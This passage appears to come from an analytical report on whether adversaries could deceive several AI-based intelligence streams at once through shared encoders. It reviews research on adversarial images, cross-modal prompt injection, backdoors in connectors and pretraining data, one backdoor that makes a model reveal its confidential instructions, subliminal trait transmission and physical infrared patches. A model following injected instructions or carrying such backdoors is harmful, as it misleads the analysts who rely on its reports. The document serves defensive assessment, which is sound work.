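Akbarian and colleagues tested the autoencoder defense against an attacker who had the autoencoder and took it into account. No attempt succeeded within 3,000 steps, and most ended with a cosine similarity below 0.19 between the altered picture and the false label. Without the autoencoder, attacks usually passed 0.8 in fewer than 1,000 steps.

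This evidence is stronger than that for most defences, but it leaves some obvious gaps. The attack relied on gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the result, and Akbarian and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder works partly by disrupting them. They didn't test a trial-and-error attack, like the one Zhang and colleagues used against Titan, which doesn't need gradients. They also stopped at 3,000 steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used 7,500 in their attacks with full access. They tested only photographs, so there is no corresponding result for a shared model's sound or heat encoders.

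### Hardening the encoder

The other approach is to change the encoder so that small alterations have less effect. The usual method is to train it on altered pictures with correct labels, but this tends to make it worse at ordinary ones. Lei, Yang and Zhang try to avoid that drawback by combining three encoders in ZePAD, a defence published in February 2026 in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*. They trained two public encoders further on altered pictures, and trained a third themselves on clean pictures only. Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system gives more weight to whichever is most confident.

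Lei and Yang also worked on the targeted attack that appeared three months later, but they tested ZePAD only against attacks that aim for any wrong answer, mainly AdvEncoder. With encoders originally trained on CIFAR10 and the same collection as the task, AdvEncoder reduced the accuracy of an undefended system to 22% on average. ZePAD raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 78%, while accuracy on clean ones stayed at about 93%. On photographs of house numbers, ZePAD raised accuracy under attack from 13% to 87%.

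The defence was less effective against stronger alterations. In a test with five encoders, average accuracy under attack was 79% when pixels could change by up to 10 brightness levels and 58% when they could change by up to 16, the limit Zhang and Fu used.

Lei and colleagues also tested ZePAD against a better-informed attacker, who had both of the public encoders it started from. In this test, which they call the white-box scenario, average accuracy on attacked CIFAR10 pictures was still 80%, compared with 14% for a system without ZePAD. But the attacker didn't have the third encoder and didn't prepare alterations against the finished system, which includes the retrained encoders and the rule that weights their answers. Akbarian and colleagues' test was more demanding in this respect.

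In a ZePAD test on animal photographs, combining three different encoders raised accuracy under attack from 35% to 59%, even without any training on altered pictures. An alteration that deceives one encoder often fails on another that learned differently, so using the same encoder everywhere gives up some protection.

ZePAD can also check for altered pictures by testing whether the encoders trained on altered pictures are noticeably more confident than the clean one. It correctly classified 83% of pictures as altered or unaltered in the best setting and 64% in the worst. Even the higher figure would be too low for a busy imagery office. If one picture in a thousand were altered and the detector were wrong 17% of the time on both altered and unaltered pictures, only about one in 200 of the pictures it flagged would be altered.

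### From several tasks to several streams

There is strong evidence that one attack on an encoder can mislead many tasks that use it. Someone who has the encoder, or a closely related model, can alter one picture so that classifiers, search tools and image generators built on the encoder treat it as another, without knowing about any of those tools. The attack often still works after light retraining, and it works on overhead images. An agency that runs five products on one imagery encoder should count their agreement about a single photograph as roughly one piece of evidence.

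Several streams are harder to mislead than one because the adversary has to reach each of them. Suppose an adversary tries to fake a missile site in every empty valley and has a one-in-ten chance of getting an altered file into each of three streams. Every altered file that gets in works, because the streams share an encoder and the adversary has a copy. If the three chances are independent, all three streams report a false site in one empty valley in a thousand. In the earlier calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack lowered the probability of a real site after three matching reports from 98% to 82%. That is a serious loss, but the probability would fall to 5% if a single intrusion, with the same one-in-ten chance of success, corrupted all three streams.

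The chances may not be independent, however. A spy in a processing centre that handles all three streams could alter all of them. An adversary also has some control over what the other side collects, because it makes its own radio transmissions and can plant newspaper articles. If this makes the signals and open sources easy to fake and only the photograph is hard, the chance of faking all three is back to nearly one in ten.

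A shared encoder matters less in that case than it first appears to. Most of the deception is traditional, using false radio traffic and a false story that would mislead a human linguist as well as a model. The altered photograph removes the one stream that might have contradicted them, much as the satellite image of the wall contradicted Curveball.

To test whether a common aim point works across streams, researchers would need to take a photograph, a recording and a text about one real event, alter each towards the same false event, and run them through separate report-writing systems built on one encoder. They would then count how often the finished reports agreed on the falsehood, and compare that with systems built on different encoders. The reports would need to match on details as well as the general subject. An embedding near "missile site" doesn't specify which valley the launcher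 is in or when it arrived, so analysts who compare those details could still find the streams disagree.

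## Does a flaw reached through one kind of input open the others?

A flaw reached through one kind of input can also expose the model through others, though in most experiments the adversary still had to prepare something for each kind. Models that accept pictures, sound and text usually pass all three to one language model, so an adversary could reach a weakness in that language model through any of them. Speech and writing are the easiest to affect together, because the model ends up handling them in nearly the same way. Pictures are less predictable. Researchers have used altered pictures to trigger flaws they had planted through text alone, but success rates ranged from zero to 100% depending on the model.

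### How pictures, sound and words become one sequence

A language model works on vectors. When someone gives it the newspaper paragraph from the valley, the software splits the text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector in a table. All these vectors have the same length.

The photograph needs more steps. The software divides it into small squares, called patches, and an image encoder turns them into vectors. A small network, called a *connector* or projector, then converts those vectors to the length and form of the language model's word vectors. The software processes the radio call in much the same way, using a spectrogram, an audio encoder and a connector.

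The software then joins all the vectors into one sequence. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, describe it, the language model receives this sequence "without any modality distinction". If a patch of the photograph happened to produce exactly the vector that the table holds for "grain", the model would treat that patch much as it treats the word. (Some models keep pictures on a separate route and let the language model consult them, which is a different design.)

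Developers often start with a finished language model and fit the other inputs to it. *The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that accept both speech and text are usually trained. Developers first adjust the audio encoder and connector, leaving the language model unchanged, so that sounds produce vectors the language model can already interpret. Later, they train all the parts together. The model therefore processes speech using what it learned from text, including anything it learned wrongly.

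### How close speech and text have to be

Chen and colleagues state a bound on how differently a model can treat speech and text with the same meaning. Suppose somebody gives the model a large set of messages, once in writing and once read aloud. Let *z* be the model's internal representation of a message at a late stage of processing. The written messages give one probability distribution over *z*, and the spoken ones give another. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far apart the two are:

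$$D(P_{\text{audio}}\,\|\,P_{\text{text}})=\sum_z P_{\text{audio}}(z)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{audio}}(z)}{P_{\text{text}}(z)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows when speech often produces representations that text rarely produces. For comparison, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.02 from a fair coin, since 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02.

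Now take any set of outputs *U*, such as all answers that call the site a grain depot. Let *g*(*z*) be the probability that the model gives one of those answers when its internal representation is *z*. The rest of the network is the same for speech and text, so *g* is the same too, and the two probabilities differ by

$$P_{\text{audio}}(U)-P_{\text{text}}(U)=\sum_z g(z)\,\big[P_{\text{audio}}(z)-P_{\text{text}}(z)\big]$$

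Because *g*(*z*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when *g* is 1 wherever speech is the more probable source of *z*, and 0 everywhere else. That largest value is called the total variation distance. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that it is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. So if the divergence is below δ,

$$\big|P_{\text{audio}}(U)-P_{\text{text}}(U)\big|\le\sqrt{\delta/2}$$

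With δ = 0.02, the limit is √0.01, or 0.1. If the model calls the site a grain depot after 90% of the written messages, it must do so after at least 80% of the spoken ones. The coins' chances of landing heads differ by 0.1, so the limit can be almost exact.

Chen and colleagues derived the bound for a study of prompts designed to evade a model's safety training, and found that prompts that worked in writing often worked as speech too. They estimated the divergence for three sets of prompts on each of two models. The estimates were 0.02, 0.22 and 3.33 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and all above 3 for InteractiveOmni. The bound reaches 1 at δ = 2 and rules nothing out beyond that, so it was informative in only two of the six cases. A high divergence also doesn't prove that a model will treat speech and text differently.

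Good behaviour can carry over between kinds of input, as bad behaviour can. The models mostly refused plain harmful requests, whether written or spoken, and the divergence between the two forms was sometimes small for these requests too. An agency that corrects a model's mistake about a written phrase may therefore also correct it for the spoken phrase.

The bound applies less directly to corroboration, because it assumes that the speech and the text mean the same thing. A fuel order over the radio and a newspaper notice about a closed road mean different things, so the bound doesn't imply that a model will misjudge both. Chen and colleagues also used clear, computer-generated speech. A noisy intercept would probably produce representations further from those of its transcript.

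This uncertainty disappears if a signals office transcribes its calls and passes the text to the language model that the open-source office uses, because the two streams then share everything after the transcript. If the transcript is accurate, δ is zero, and a sentence has the same effect whether someone spoke it over the radio or printed it in a newspaper. Separate transcription software would make only the transcription errors independent. In Billa's comparison of speech systems, most of the joint errors on news topics arose after both systems had recognised the words correctly.

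### Instructions inside the collected material

A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is supposed to examine in the same sequence, so it can mistake part of the material for an instruction and follow it. Placing text in the material to cause this mistake is called *prompt injection*. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a cross-modal form in which the instruction is inside a picture or a recording. Unlike the adversarial illusions described earlier, this attack works through the meaning of the instruction.

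Specialised software is less exposed to instructions planted in its inputs. A vehicle detector doesn't interpret a sentence painted on a roof, but a general model can interpret that sentence, a radio call or a newspaper article, and it might follow instructions in any of them.

How far one message spreads depends on how the analyst uses the model. If the photograph, the call and the paragraph are in one conversation, an instruction in the paragraph could change how the model describes the photograph. The adversary would then need to get into only the easiest stream to corrupt all three reports. This is the case where the probability of a real missile site fell to 5%. If the model handles each item in a separate conversation, the adversary has to plant the message in all three items.

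*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared attacks that pushed models towards the same wrong answer through a text prompt, on-screen writing and speech. The table gives the attacks' success rates for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the MMA-Bench benchmark.

| How the misleading message arrived | Questions about the picture | Questions about the sound |
|---|---|---|
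| Text prompt | 59% | 72% |
| Visible writing | 50% | 46% |
| Speech | 24% | 35% |

All three routes worked, but some worked much better than others, and the order changed from model to model. On another benchmark, WorldSense, the text prompt was the strongest route against Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 47%, while visible writing was the strongest against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 57%. These figures don't show how often the same message succeeded by every route on the same question, which is what an adversary would need to mislead several streams at once.

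Researchers have studied sound much less than pictures. Of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 58 involved images or video and only nine involved audio. A newer benchmark, *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026), tested instructions hidden in audio. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-4o Audio Preview were vulnerable to a wider range of them than lighter models such as MiniCPM-o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. An agency can't assume that a more capable model will be better at ignoring instructions in an intercepted call.

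Using different models for different streams protects against some injections more than others. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text strings that a computer had optimised against one small model, Qwen3-4B. The strings succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on three larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This suggests the weakness was specific to the Qwen family. But in a large public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the attacks that beat the most robust models also worked widely on models from other companies. Such attacks seem to exploit something that instruction-following models share, so changing suppliers offers less protection against them.

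### Reaching a planted flaw through another input

An injected message has to change the model's behavior anew each time, while a backdoor is already part of the model and only needs a trigger. If somebody has planted a backdoor that responds to a certain word, can a photograph without that word set it off?

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether pictures can set off a backdoor planted through text. They used 13 models that accept both, from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families. They paired each of four unwanted behaviours, such as refusing to answer, with each of four kinds of text trigger, which made 16 backdoored versions of each model and 208 in all. They planted the backdoors with text alone, which left the image encoders unchanged. They then gave the models ordinary text with altered pictures, and called it "backdoor infection" when the pictures set off the planted behaviour.

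The reasoning behind the test follows from the single sequence. If the trigger word works because its vector is somewhere in the sequence, the same vector should work when it comes from a picture. To measure the effect, Wang, Yang and colleagues compared how often the behaviour occurred with no trigger ($A_0$), with the text trigger ($A_{\text{text}}$) and with the altered picture ($A_{\text{image}}$). Their relative-improvement score is

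$$R=\begin{cases}\dfrac{A_{\text{image}}-A_0}{A_{\text{text}}-A_0} & \text{if the altered picture makes the behaviour more common}\\[2ex]\dfrac{A_{\text{image}}-A_0}{A_0} & \text{if it makes the behaviour less common}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests normally, 60% with the trigger word and 40% with the altered picture. The word raises the refusal rate by 50 percentage points and the picture raises it by 30, so the score is 30/50, or 0.6. A score above 1 means that the picture had a larger effect than the word.

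Most of the scores were above zero, and several were above 1. This is good evidence that pictures can trigger a flaw planted through text. It is weaker evidence that they do so reliably, because any increase gives a positive score. A score can also be high because the text trigger is weak. If the word raises refusals from 10% to 15% and the picture raises them from 10% to 25%, the score is 3, although the model still answers three out of four requests when shown the picture.

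A separate test on eight of the backdoored models shows the difficulty better. For each model, the researchers took 100 real photographs and searched for a small alteration to each that would produce the planted behaviour. They succeeded with all 100 photographs on one LLaVA model, and with 83 and 48 on two small InternVL models. They succeeded with only four photographs on each of two other models, and with none on the remaining three before the search reached its limit.

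The attack also requires full access to the model and knowledge of the original trigger. Whoever planted the backdoor would know the trigger, but might not have the agency's final version of the model. In the tests on real photographs, the researchers excluded 26 of the 208 versions because they gave unusable answers or showed the planted behaviour without any trigger. The researchers tested only the step from text to pictures.

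Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested more directions by planting the flaw in the connector. The connector is tiny compared with the language model, and developers sometimes download it separately. The researchers used tampered examples of only one kind of input to train the connector to produce a fixed sentence, then measured how often altered inputs of each kind produced it. These are the results for PandaGPT, an open model that uses the ImageBind encoder.

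| Flaw planted through | Altered pictures | Altered sounds | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 99.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Sounds | 74.5% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Text | 92.5% | 95.0% | 99.7% |

On a second model, NExT-GPT, one kind of input triggered a flaw planted through another at least 96% of the time. The rates were lower on ChatBridge, whose connector has separate learned components for each kind of input. Altered sounds triggered a flaw planted through pictures 61% of the time, and altered pictures triggered one planted through sounds 89% of the time.

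Unaltered inputs never produced the sentence. Pictures and sounds tend to occupy somewhat different regions of a shared space, and before alteration their vectors had an average cosine of only 0.19 to 0.54 with the planted target. The adversary would therefore have to alter both the photograph and the recording, and the question put to the model would have to match the one used to plant the flaw. For text, the researchers changed the embeddings directly and didn't look for words that would produce them, so the last column doesn't show that a newspaper could print a sentence with the same effect. The rates for all three kinds of input are the best from several settings, and the pictures could change by up to 32 brightness levels, twice the limit in most of the tests on adversarial illusions.

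A planted backdoor could in principle make a model output a whole sentence that includes the place and the date, which a common aim point leaves open. Two streams that produced that sentence would then agree on those details as well. The identical wording might reveal the deception, although a report-writing model might paraphrase it first.

An earlier paper, *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025), also tested whether text could set off a backdoor planted through pictures. The results differed between variants and models. The paper suggests that the Qwen2-VL models were susceptible because they combine pictures and words more effectively than others.

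### A two-input backdoor that used only one

A planted flaw doesn't necessarily work through every input it was designed for. In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tampered with the training of InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits pictures from written instructions. They used pairs of triggers, one in the picture and one in the text, and measured how much each contributed to making the model produce an unrelated target image.

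The measure comes from game theory, where the *Shapley value* divides a joint result among the players who produced it. Let *v* be how much closer the model's output is to the attacker's image than to the correct one. With two triggers, the share of the text trigger is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when the picture trigger is already there:

$$\phi_{\text{text}}=\tfrac12\big[v(\text{text})-v(\text{none})\big]+\tfrac12\big[v(\text{both})-v(\text{picture})\big]$$

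In one configuration, the text trigger's share was 0.974 and the picture trigger's was 0.006. Each tampered training example there contained only one of the triggers, so the model had been trained on examples with only the picture trigger and still hardly responded to it. Across all 18 configurations, the picture's share never exceeded 0.14 and the text's never fell below 0.73. In every one, the two triggers together achieved slightly less than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers call this "backdoor modality collapse".

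This doesn't contradict the experiments on infection. Wang, Dai and colleagues used a fixed mark in the picture, such as a pair of glasses, and the model had to learn to respond to it. In the infection experiments, the researchers calculated the alteration to suit a model that was already finished. InstructPix2Pix also takes in the picture and the instruction by different routes, whereas the infected models put both into one sequence for a language model. An adversary who wants a simple visible mark that works without further calculation has more reason to worry about collapse than one who can obtain the finished model and alter each picture.

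Words may be the more practical trigger for several streams. A backdoor that responds to a certain phrase could activate when the phrase appears in a newspaper or a transcript, without anyone altering either file. That would affect open sources and signals, but not the photograph unless the adversary also altered it.

### Flaws inherited from a base model

Two streams that run separate copies of a model can have the same flaw if both copies come from one tampered original. *BadEncoder* (2021) showed that classifiers built for different tasks on one backdoored image encoder all inherited the backdoor, while their accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed high. The tests included encoders from Google and OpenAI that were in real use. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) extended the idea to models that answer questions about pictures. One such model described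 a living room as a cat when the trigger was present.

Both studies tested only images. An imagery office and a signals office could in theory inherit the same backdoor if both used the same image encoder, which RF-GPT makes possible. To exploit it against the signals office, an adversary would have to transmit a signal whose spectrogram contained the trigger, and the radio training might already have erased the backdoor.

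A small number of tampered training documents can plant a flaw in a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 tampered documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

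Gibberish would alarm an analyst without corroborating anything, and a believable false report may be harder to plant. The result still matters for independence because developers collect much of their training text from the same public web. If as few as 250 tampered pages are enough regardless of the amount of clean text, the same pages could put the same backdoor into models from two companies. Those models would have no common ancestor, so checking where each one came from would not reveal the shared flaw.

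Later training weakens backdoors but may not remove them. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly reduced the effect of a second backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a model that disclosed its confidential instructions when an input reached a certain length. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one without a backdoor, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed it.

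Backdoors can also persist in models that act as agents. Those in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) entered through the original training data and survived all the usual later stages of training, even though those stages used clean data. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that an attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive by strengthening it before releasing the model. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes earlier evidence on whether fine-tuning removes backdoors as mixed. An agency that fine-tunes a public model on its own transcripts might remove a backdoor, but it would be relying on luck unless it knew what to test for.

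Models can also acquire traits from the output of other models. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a teacher a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another test, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Students trained on its numbers gave malicious answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

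They found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones, and they proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version runs as follows. Teacher and student start with the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let *J* be the matrix that says how the model's outputs on some data change when its weights change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The product of the two movements is

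$$\Delta\cdot(\eta J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta)=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. With different starting weights, the two models no longer share the same *J*, and the argument fails.

Later papers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model, and reports that it disappeared when training adjusted all the weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed it when they adjusted all the weights of a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights and training data. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the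 comparison group, with a median increase among them of 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

A common base therefore seems to make hidden transmission much stronger, but it isn't necessary. These experiments mostly tested preferences for animals, and a tendency to mistake launchers for silos might not pass between models in the same way. If it did, an agency could link two streams by using one large model to write training examples for both, and a reviewer who read every example might find nothing wrong.

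## What still keeps the streams apart?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fed altered files directly into a model on their own computers. An adversary trying to mislead a real intelligence service would have a harder job. A camera, a heat sensor and a radar respond to different physical properties, so an object may give a false reading on one and a normal reading on the others. Separately trained models store information in different ways. An outsider can rarely get altered material into three collection systems at the right time, and a model that receives all the streams might detect contradictions between them.

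These are good reasons to doubt that one attack would corrupt several streams. But sharing a backbone removes the protection that comes from different internal representations, and publishing the backbone makes an attack much easier to prepare. Sensor physics still protects the streams in both cases, but only against deception at the scene. Someone who alters the files after collection, as in the adversarial illusions described earlier, doesn't have to deceive a sensor.

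### One object, two sensors

An ordinary camera records reflected light, while a thermal infrared camera records the heat that objects give off. A printed pattern that confuses software analysing ordinary images may be almost invisible to a thermal camera. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that attacks on ordinary photographs rely on colour contrast and fine texture. A thermal image has a single channel and usually a low resolution, and heat blurs fine detail as it spreads through materials.

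This protects a thermal camera from attacks designed for an ordinary one, but it doesn't make the thermal camera hard to fool. Hu and colleagues designed smooth, cold patches for infrared alone, and in physical tests the patches hid pedestrians from the detection software 92.59% of the time.

To fool both cameras, an attacker needs a property that both of them register. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses the shape of patches made from white insulating material, which appears white in an ordinary image and as an area of different temperature in a thermal one. A computer searched for outlines that would hide a pedestrian from two detectors, one for each kind of image. It scored each outline by its result against the detector it fooled less, and an attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the person.

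| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Digital, YOLOv3 detectors | 73.3% |
| Digital, Faster R-CNN detectors | 69.2% |
| Digital, ordinary shapes such as circles and squares | 5.2% |
| Physical, indoors, facing the cameras at 4 metres | 73.5% |
| Physical, at 6 metres | 71.0% |
| Physical, viewed from 15° to the side | 67.0% |
| Physical, sitting down | 61.5% |
| Physical, outdoors | 57.0% |
| Physical, viewed from 30° to the side | 46.5% |

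The patches succeeded less often at an angle partly because of their design. An extended version of the work, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), reports that optimising the outline for several angles at once raised success by about 30 percentage points on average. When the computer also chose where to put the patches, they succeeded between 67.5% and 83.3% of the time against six types of detector. In physical tests on a car, the success rate was 96.5% at one metre and 83.5% at five.

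In *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, Hu and Shi (2023) designed a patch with a layer for each sensor, a coloured print on the front and a cooling material behind it. Digital attacks on vehicle detectors succeeded 98% of the time. In physical tests from five angles, the patch defeated the infrared detector every time and the visible one 87.5% of the time. DETR, a newer type of detector, was harder to deceive. Digital attacks on its visible and infrared versions together succeeded only half the time.

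Temperature makes such patches unreliable, because sun, wind and weather change it. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, relied on the material instead. The heat that a surface radiates per unit area is

$$j=\varepsilon\sigma T^4$$

where *T* is its absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and ε is its emissivity, a property of the material that lies between 0 and 1. Polished aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.15 and industrial ceramic about 0.90, so at the same temperature the ceramic radiates six times as much. If both cool from 27°C to 7°C, each radiates about 24% less, but the ratio is still six. A pattern made of the two materials therefore keeps its contrast in infrared as the weather changes, and a coating can give it an unrelated pattern in visible light. Huang and colleagues tested this in simulations, where it deceived leading detectors that combine both kinds of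 image.

One object can deceive two sensors even if they don't share a model. The visible and infrared detectors were separate in the work by Wei and colleagues and by Hu and Shi. An agency that ran a different backbone for each sensor would still be exposed to this kind of deception.

These results come from conditions very different from those in the valley, though. The physical tests took place within a few metres of the cameras, while a satellite is hundreds of kilometres up. The patches hid people and cars, which could help conceal a launcher but not invent one. Visible and infrared cameras also both image the same surface, so an attacker can try to fool both by altering it, but covering a launcher has no effect on a radio call or a newspaper notice.

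### Radar

Synthetic aperture radar, the usual kind on satellites, sends out microwave pulses from a series of positions and combines the echoes into an image. It works at night and through cloud. It does not detect colour or warmth, so neither the white patches nor the cold ones were designed to affect it.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, report that nobody had physically demonstrated an adversarial attack on such a radar. The published attacks described as physical, including their own, are all simulations. They calculated the echoes from four corner reflectors (metal plates joined at right angles, which return a strong signal) and added them to real radar images of military vehicles. Software then misidentified the vehicle 69.1% of the time. The simulated attacker didn't know the radar's viewing direction, but did know the recognition model and the radar's technical specifications.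 The aim was also modest, since any misidentification counted as a success.

Attacks on the finished radar image are easier. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) slightly warped radar images, mostly in the background around the vehicle. With full access to the model, the attack succeeded 78.6% of the time on average across eight recognition models. Such models often learn to rely more on the background than on the vehicle, and the attack exploited this. Zhang, Qin and colleagues acknowledge that producing the same distortion in a real radar's signal remains challenging, but suggest deceptive jamming might eventually do it.

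Once an attacker can access the digital image, radar may be the weaker stream. Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, argue that the noise and low contrast of radar images make classifiers more sensitive to small changes than they are with ordinary photographs. People also find radar images hard to interpret. Lemeire and colleagues point out that the victim therefore probably depends on software, and the attacker has less need to be subtle. An analyst who would notice something odd in a photograph of the launcher might accept the software's classification of the radar image.

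An object that deceives a camera, a heat sensor and a radar together would be much harder to make than any of these. Hu and Shi listed it as future work in 2023. For now, adding radar to the other two sensors protects well against a decoy or a cover, but poorly against an attacker inside the processing system.

### Why separate models give some protection

Altered pictures that fool one image classifier often fool others, but researchers had repeatedly failed to make certain image attacks transfer between vision-language models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed that transfer depends on what the attack changes. Changes to the raw input can transfer because models trained on similar data learn to give similar outputs for the same input. Changes to a model's internal representation usually don't, because two models can reach the same output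 through quite different internal numbers.

They prove this for a simple case. Let a network turn an input *x* into a list of *H* internal numbers, φ(*x*), and then into a score by weighting and adding those numbers:

$$f(x)=w\cdot\varphi(x)$$

Suppose a second network gives exactly the same score for every input, but its internal numbers are a rotated version of the first network's. If *Q* is the matrix for the rotation, then

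$$\tilde\varphi(x)=Q^{-1}\varphi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\mathsf T}w$$

Because the two networks always give the same score, any altered input harms both equally. Now suppose somebody adds a small change δ directly to the internal numbers. It moves the first network's score by *w*·δ and the second's by *w*·(*Q*δ). For a change of limited size, the one that does the most harm to the first network points in the same direction as *w*. The share of that harm which reaches the second network is

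$$R=\frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. If there were only two internal numbers and the second network had them rotated by 90 degrees, a change that moved the first network's score by 0.5 would leave the second's where it was.

With many internal numbers, a random rotation nearly always comes close to that. The average size of *R*, ignoring its sign, is about

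$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For *H* = 4,096, the size in several of the language models that Gupta and colleagues tested, this is roughly 0.012. The harm to the second network would typically be about 1% as large, and half the time its score would move in the opposite direction. By their bound, the chance that the effect on the second network is at least a tenth as large as on the first is less than three in a billion.

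The same formula shows what an agency gives up by sharing a backbone. The internal numbers are then identical, *Q* changes nothing, θ is zero and *R* = 1. All of the harm carries over. (This assumes that the two streams also weight the numbers in the same way. If they have different task models on top, the effect depends on how similar the two sets of weights are.)

Whether models share an internal representation matters more for separate streams than for two models that examine the same photograph. Nobody can add a pattern of pixels to a radio recording, so an attack cannot transfer between a photograph and a recording through the raw input, but it can transfer through a shared representation. If each stream has its own independently trained model, an attack on one representation has little effect on the other. That protection is lost if the models share a backbone or if developers have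 deliberately aligned their encoders. The formula covers only what happens after the harmful change is inside the model, so an outsider would still have to find a photograph and a recording that each produce that change.

Gupta and colleagues checked the theory on ten image classifiers with the same design and training data, which differed only in their random starting points. They searched for changes that would make the classifiers mistake one kind of object for another. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers the researchers hadn't used in the search. Changes to the internal numbers worked on the original classifier but mostly failed on the others. Changes in the first layer sometimes transferred, possibly because the classifiers' representations had not yet diverged much.

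Real models with a common ancestor behaved more like a shared backbone. The researchers made 13 related versions of one Llama 3 model by fine-tuning it on three different datasets and saving copies during training. The average cosine similarity between two versions' internal representations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the representation of one version consistently worked on others, often as well as on the original. Two agencies that fine-tuned the same public model on their own secret data could therefore be less independent than their different data would suggest. However, no version was fine-tuned for more than 800 steps, and much longer training might make them less similar.

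No two of the vision-language models compared had similar representations of the same picture just after the connector, which links the image encoder to the language model, but by the last layer, models with the same language backbone did. When the researchers altered the connector's output instead of the picture, the alteration transferred to other models. Different connectors thus seem to protect a language model that several systems share, but only against attacks made through a picture. In separate tests on 16 vision-language models, harmful text often transferred, with some sign of a stronger effect between models with the same language backbone. The image encoder made little difference.

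The theory is consistent with some altered pictures transferring between vision-language models. The altered overhead images that Fu and colleagues tested did transfer, but each alteration only had to make one picture resemble one other picture. The attacks that failed had the harder task of finding a single image that would override a model's instructions whatever the request. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this difference may partly explain the conflicting results.

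They also acknowledge that the proof doesn't fully match real networks, which differ from one another by more than a rotation. They didn't test models that process pictures and text together from the start, as most leading models do. Some evidence suggests that representations become more alike as models grow. If that continues, buying models from separate companies will give less protection than 0.012 implies.

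### What an outsider lacks

The experiments gave attackers a lot of help. Wei and colleagues did not need to know how the detectors worked internally, but they did need the detectors' confidence scores to see after each attempt whether they were getting closer. Hu and Shi needed an average of 43 such attempts against one pair of detectors and 580 against DETR. An adversary who paints a cover for a launcher gets no score back from an American imagery office. At most, it may learn that nobody seems to have reacted, which could mean that the cover worked or that the office is keeping its discovery secret.

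Publishing a backbone removes some of these difficulties and leaves others as they were.

| What the adversary lacks | What changes if the backbone is public |
|---|---|
| The model itself | The adversary has the original, though not the agency's retrained version |
| The preprocessing | The standard steps are usually public, but the agency may have added its own |
| Feedback | The adversary can rehearse on its own copy, but still can't see the agency's results |
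| A way into each collection path | Nothing |
| Control over timing | Nothing |
| Details that match across streams | Nothing |

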